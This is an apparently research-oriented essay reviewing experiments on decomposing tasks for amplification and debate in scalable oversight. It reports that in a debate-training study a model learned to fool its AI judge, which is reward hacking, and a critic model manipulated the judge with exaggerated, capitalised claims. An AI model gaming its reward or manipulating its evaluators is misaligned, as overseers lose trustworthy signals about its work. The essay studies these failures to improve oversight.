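To apply the method to amplification, designers would have to describe the whole process of splitting questions and combining answers as a fixed computation. The model would have to run all of it, so the tree of subquestions could be no larger than the model could work through.

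## What experiments show about decomposing tasks

Most experiments on decomposition guarantee at least one of the three conditions by design. The researchers might choose tasks they already know how to split, or give the debaters a text that contains every answer. A good result can then be evidence about the remaining conditions, but not about those guaranteed by design.

### Splits written by a program

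The 2018 amplification experiments by Christiano and colleagues covered five algorithmic tasks, including the shuffling and shortest-route tasks, and used a program in place of the human H.

| Task | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a shuffle k times | Halve k | 7,000 |
| Find one variable's value in a list of assignments | Look up its definition, then ask for the variables it uses | 6,000 |
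| Find the label that a group of connected points shares | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

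Amplification needed at worst modestly more training steps than supervised learning from tens of millions of correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question.

These experiments test the answerability condition, since X had to learn to answer the program's subquestions reliably, and it did. But the existence and finding conditions held automatically, because the researchers picked tasks with a known rule for splitting them. The program also got correct answers to its simplest questions, such as a single value of the function, without using X.

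The experiments therefore can't show whether people can decompose real tasks. Real tasks would also need more calls than the experiments did, because a model needs far more examples to imitate a person than to learn a short program's choices.

### People who choose the questions

Ought, a research nonprofit, tried decomposition with human participants. In its early experiments, which it called factored generation, participants split a task, delegated the parts, and used the results to complete the whole, much as H does in amplification. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), tasks of any interesting complexity needed extremely large trees of subtasks.

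Ought considered having experts answer whole branches so that participants could concentrate on the hardest ones. An adversary could choose which branches to expand by looking for places where decomposition failed. This was already close to having people evaluate experts' answers, and in March 2019 Ought switched to that approach, which it called factored evaluation. Ought had moved from something like amplification toward something like debate because of the size of the trees.

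In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a false one. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge then decided in the same way which answer was honest. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review.

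The judges chose the questions, so the experiment tests the finding condition for people. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as participants played, but many of the strategies they tried worked only for album reviews or for the game's particular rules. Ought's staff also struggled to devise good strategies. One proposal was for the judge to ask the experts which procedure to use and then follow it, which would let the experts choose the decomposition. Ought didn't think any of the proposals was sufficient on its own, and hadn't shown that the method worked reliably.

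The trees were still too large. Twenty-two people worked on one for more than two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, without producing a final answer. Ought then introduced a rule under which the experts explored only one path and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. This is good evidence that people find a whole tree hard to complete, even for a question about one album review. Ought reported no accuracy figures for either version, so this doesn't show that exploring one path gives more accurate verdicts.

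Ought also trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to imitate how people split questions, a skill H′ would have to learn in amplification. To estimate how many cells a frog has, for example, a person might ask for the volume of the frog and the volume of one cell, then divide. On estimation questions like this, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Its splits may have been useful more often than that, since a split can differ from the human one and still work. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-2.

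### Arguments checked one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts choose the decomposition instead of the judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a small argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

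Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence for it. At least four judges assessed each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, and its main analysis covers 49 arguments.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
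| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

This experiment tests the existence condition, since people who already knew the answer chose the decompositions. The results support it only weakly. Ought picked the passing thresholds after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false acceptances rare. With other thresholds, the accuracy of the largest arguments fell to 59% or 55%. The experiment also couldn't show that adding a level of subclaims helped.

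The errors are more informative than the accuracy figures. Ought examined them at a threshold where nine false claims were accepted and twelve true ones rejected. In eight of the nine wrong acceptances, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic approach to history. The judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to establish the conclusion, and the second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations.

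A debater could have pointed out that gap in one sentence, so this error is more informative about the rules than about whether the claim could be decomposed.

Half of the twelve wrong rejections would be harder to fix, because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect and so was hard to fit into a small tree. For example, a whole paragraph of admiring description might convey that a film is good, even though no single sentence shows it. Ought expected larger trees to help but didn't test them.

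Even these results probably overstate how well decomposition works, because the same expert wrote each claim and the argument for it, with instructions to pick claims that suited a tree of this size.

### Debates without a tree

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates between people about science fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story defended different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read it had to pick the right one. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, the paper also tested "consultancy", in which the judge talked to only one person, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

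Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter and revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story.

These debates were not recursive. The debaters wrote ordinary prose, the judge read all of it and could ask questions, and no rule required anyone to split a claim or continue with just one part of it. Michael and colleagues contrast this with the explicit recursive structure of the 2020 physics debates. Their result supports the claim that an opponent helps a judge, but it doesn't test whether following a single path through a large tree works.

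The experiment does bear on existence and finding. For most of these questions, a short set of quotations and arguments was enough to lead a judge to the right answer, but finding that set was harder. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. That suggests people have trouble asking the right questions when nobody volunteers the answer, though the copies of X in amplification, unlike the dishonest consultants, aren't trying to hide anything.

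Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Claims were unusually easy to answer in their experiment, because a debater who doubted one could search a story of about 28,000 characters. Two physicists who disagree about an iceberg have no such text to search. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, DeepMind researchers also tried debate with language models on tasks without a hidden text, such as difficult science questions, and didn't get positive results.

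### Models that choose the splits

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual roles in amplification. A language model, GPT-5-mini, split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and gave its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the results into a final answer. The study used this method on 191 questions on which the model had been least confident.

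| Task | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Questions about long stories | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Factual questions that need a web search | +10 |
| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

The finding condition clearly failed on the deception tasks. Given a conversation in which an AI system offered gardening advice and might have been acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the system was acting suspiciously. Correct answers to every subtask would therefore not have answered the main question. Models, like people, can overlook the most important subquestion.

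The gains are harder to interpret. Only 0.5% of the subtasks for the long stories went to people, so the 25-point improvement is almost no evidence about whether people can answer the parts. Each task also had few questions, and the participants weren't experts, which matters most for the graduate-level science questions. Nobody was rewarded for finding a bad split, so the study shows what a model does when asked to decompose a question, but not what it would learn to do in a debate.

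In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to choose decompositions in prover-estimator debate. In this kind of debate, Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob gives a probability for each part. The questions came from the same collection of long stories that Michael and colleagues used, and a stronger model judged the final claims.

Alice and Bob both failed to learn. Alice had trouble finding relevant subclaims: hers often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and her strategy hardly changed during training. Bob's failure concerns the answerability of the subclaims. His accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate his probabilities were all close to 50%, even though he had the story in front of him.

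Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale isn't the only cause. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. If a model can't write a relevant subclaim, training has nothing useful to reward under any rules, and much stronger models exist that might be able to write one. Guan and Hou also had to keep the trees shallow and didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it remains untested whether prover-estimator debate stops trained models from obfuscating.

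### Training against a critic

Other recent experiments train a model against a critic instead of having it split claims. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had Alice solve competition mathematics problems and Bob criticise the solutions. A language model judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdict was the training reward.

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked early and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers.

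Alice writes out her whole solution, so this experiment tests something closer to answerability: whether Bob can recognise a mistake in front of him and make the judge see it. It doesn't test whether he can find his way through a tree that nobody has written down. Bob pointed out specific errors, but he also wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his visible criticism, he fooled the judge and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

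Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether the critic needs training. It approximated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. The main experiments covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate than selecting by the judge's opinion alone. Selecting the strongest criticisms made no clear further difference.

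Debate's advantage in choosing decompositions is supposed to come from training the chooser to win. In these experiments, a critic that followed instructions did about as well as one under pressure to win. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to help. The critics also chose objections to a finished answer, which may take less skill than choosing how to split a hard question. Arcadia Alignment leaves debates that recursively split claims to future work.

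The existence condition also depends on who the judge is. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only when the weaker model judging it was above a certain level of capability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people and models differed in debates where each side defended an assigned statement. A leaf that a person can settle might therefore be too hard for the model that replaces the person during most of training.

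### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare amplification and debate on the same tasks with the same judges. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) provides a way to compare oversight methods, but its debaters argue for assigned answers in short statements and are not instructed to decompose anything. Ought tried versions of both approaches, but on different tasks.

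A fair test would give debate and amplification the same questions, starting model and amount of human time. The questions would need known answers that the judges couldn't work out alone. To test whether a sound decomposition exists, experts could write the best argument tree they can for each question, and judges could check every leaf and every claim that the answers to the subquestions settle the larger question.

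Researchers would need to compare the splits that people and trained debaters choose. They could fill in the correct answer to each part and see how often those answers lead to the correct answer to the whole. To test whether each part can be answered on its own, they could give the same parts to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the rest of the argument. They would also have to train some debaters specifically to defend false answers, then measure how often an honest opponent finds the false leaf.

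Exchanging splits between the two methods would help explain any difference in their results. Suppose amplification answers 60% of the questions correctly and debate answers 75%. If amplification also reaches 75% when H uses the honest debaters' splits, debate's lead probably comes from choosing better splits. If amplification stays at 60%, the lead probably comes from something else, such as an opponent catching mistakes. The comparison should use the accuracy of the trained models' own answers.

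Some of the questions should also have parts that remain hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. Experts may disagree about that even when they consider it separately from the rest of a safety assessment. We don't yet know how much easier such parts are to judge than the whole, and we couldn't find out from a test that used only stories and mathematics problems.
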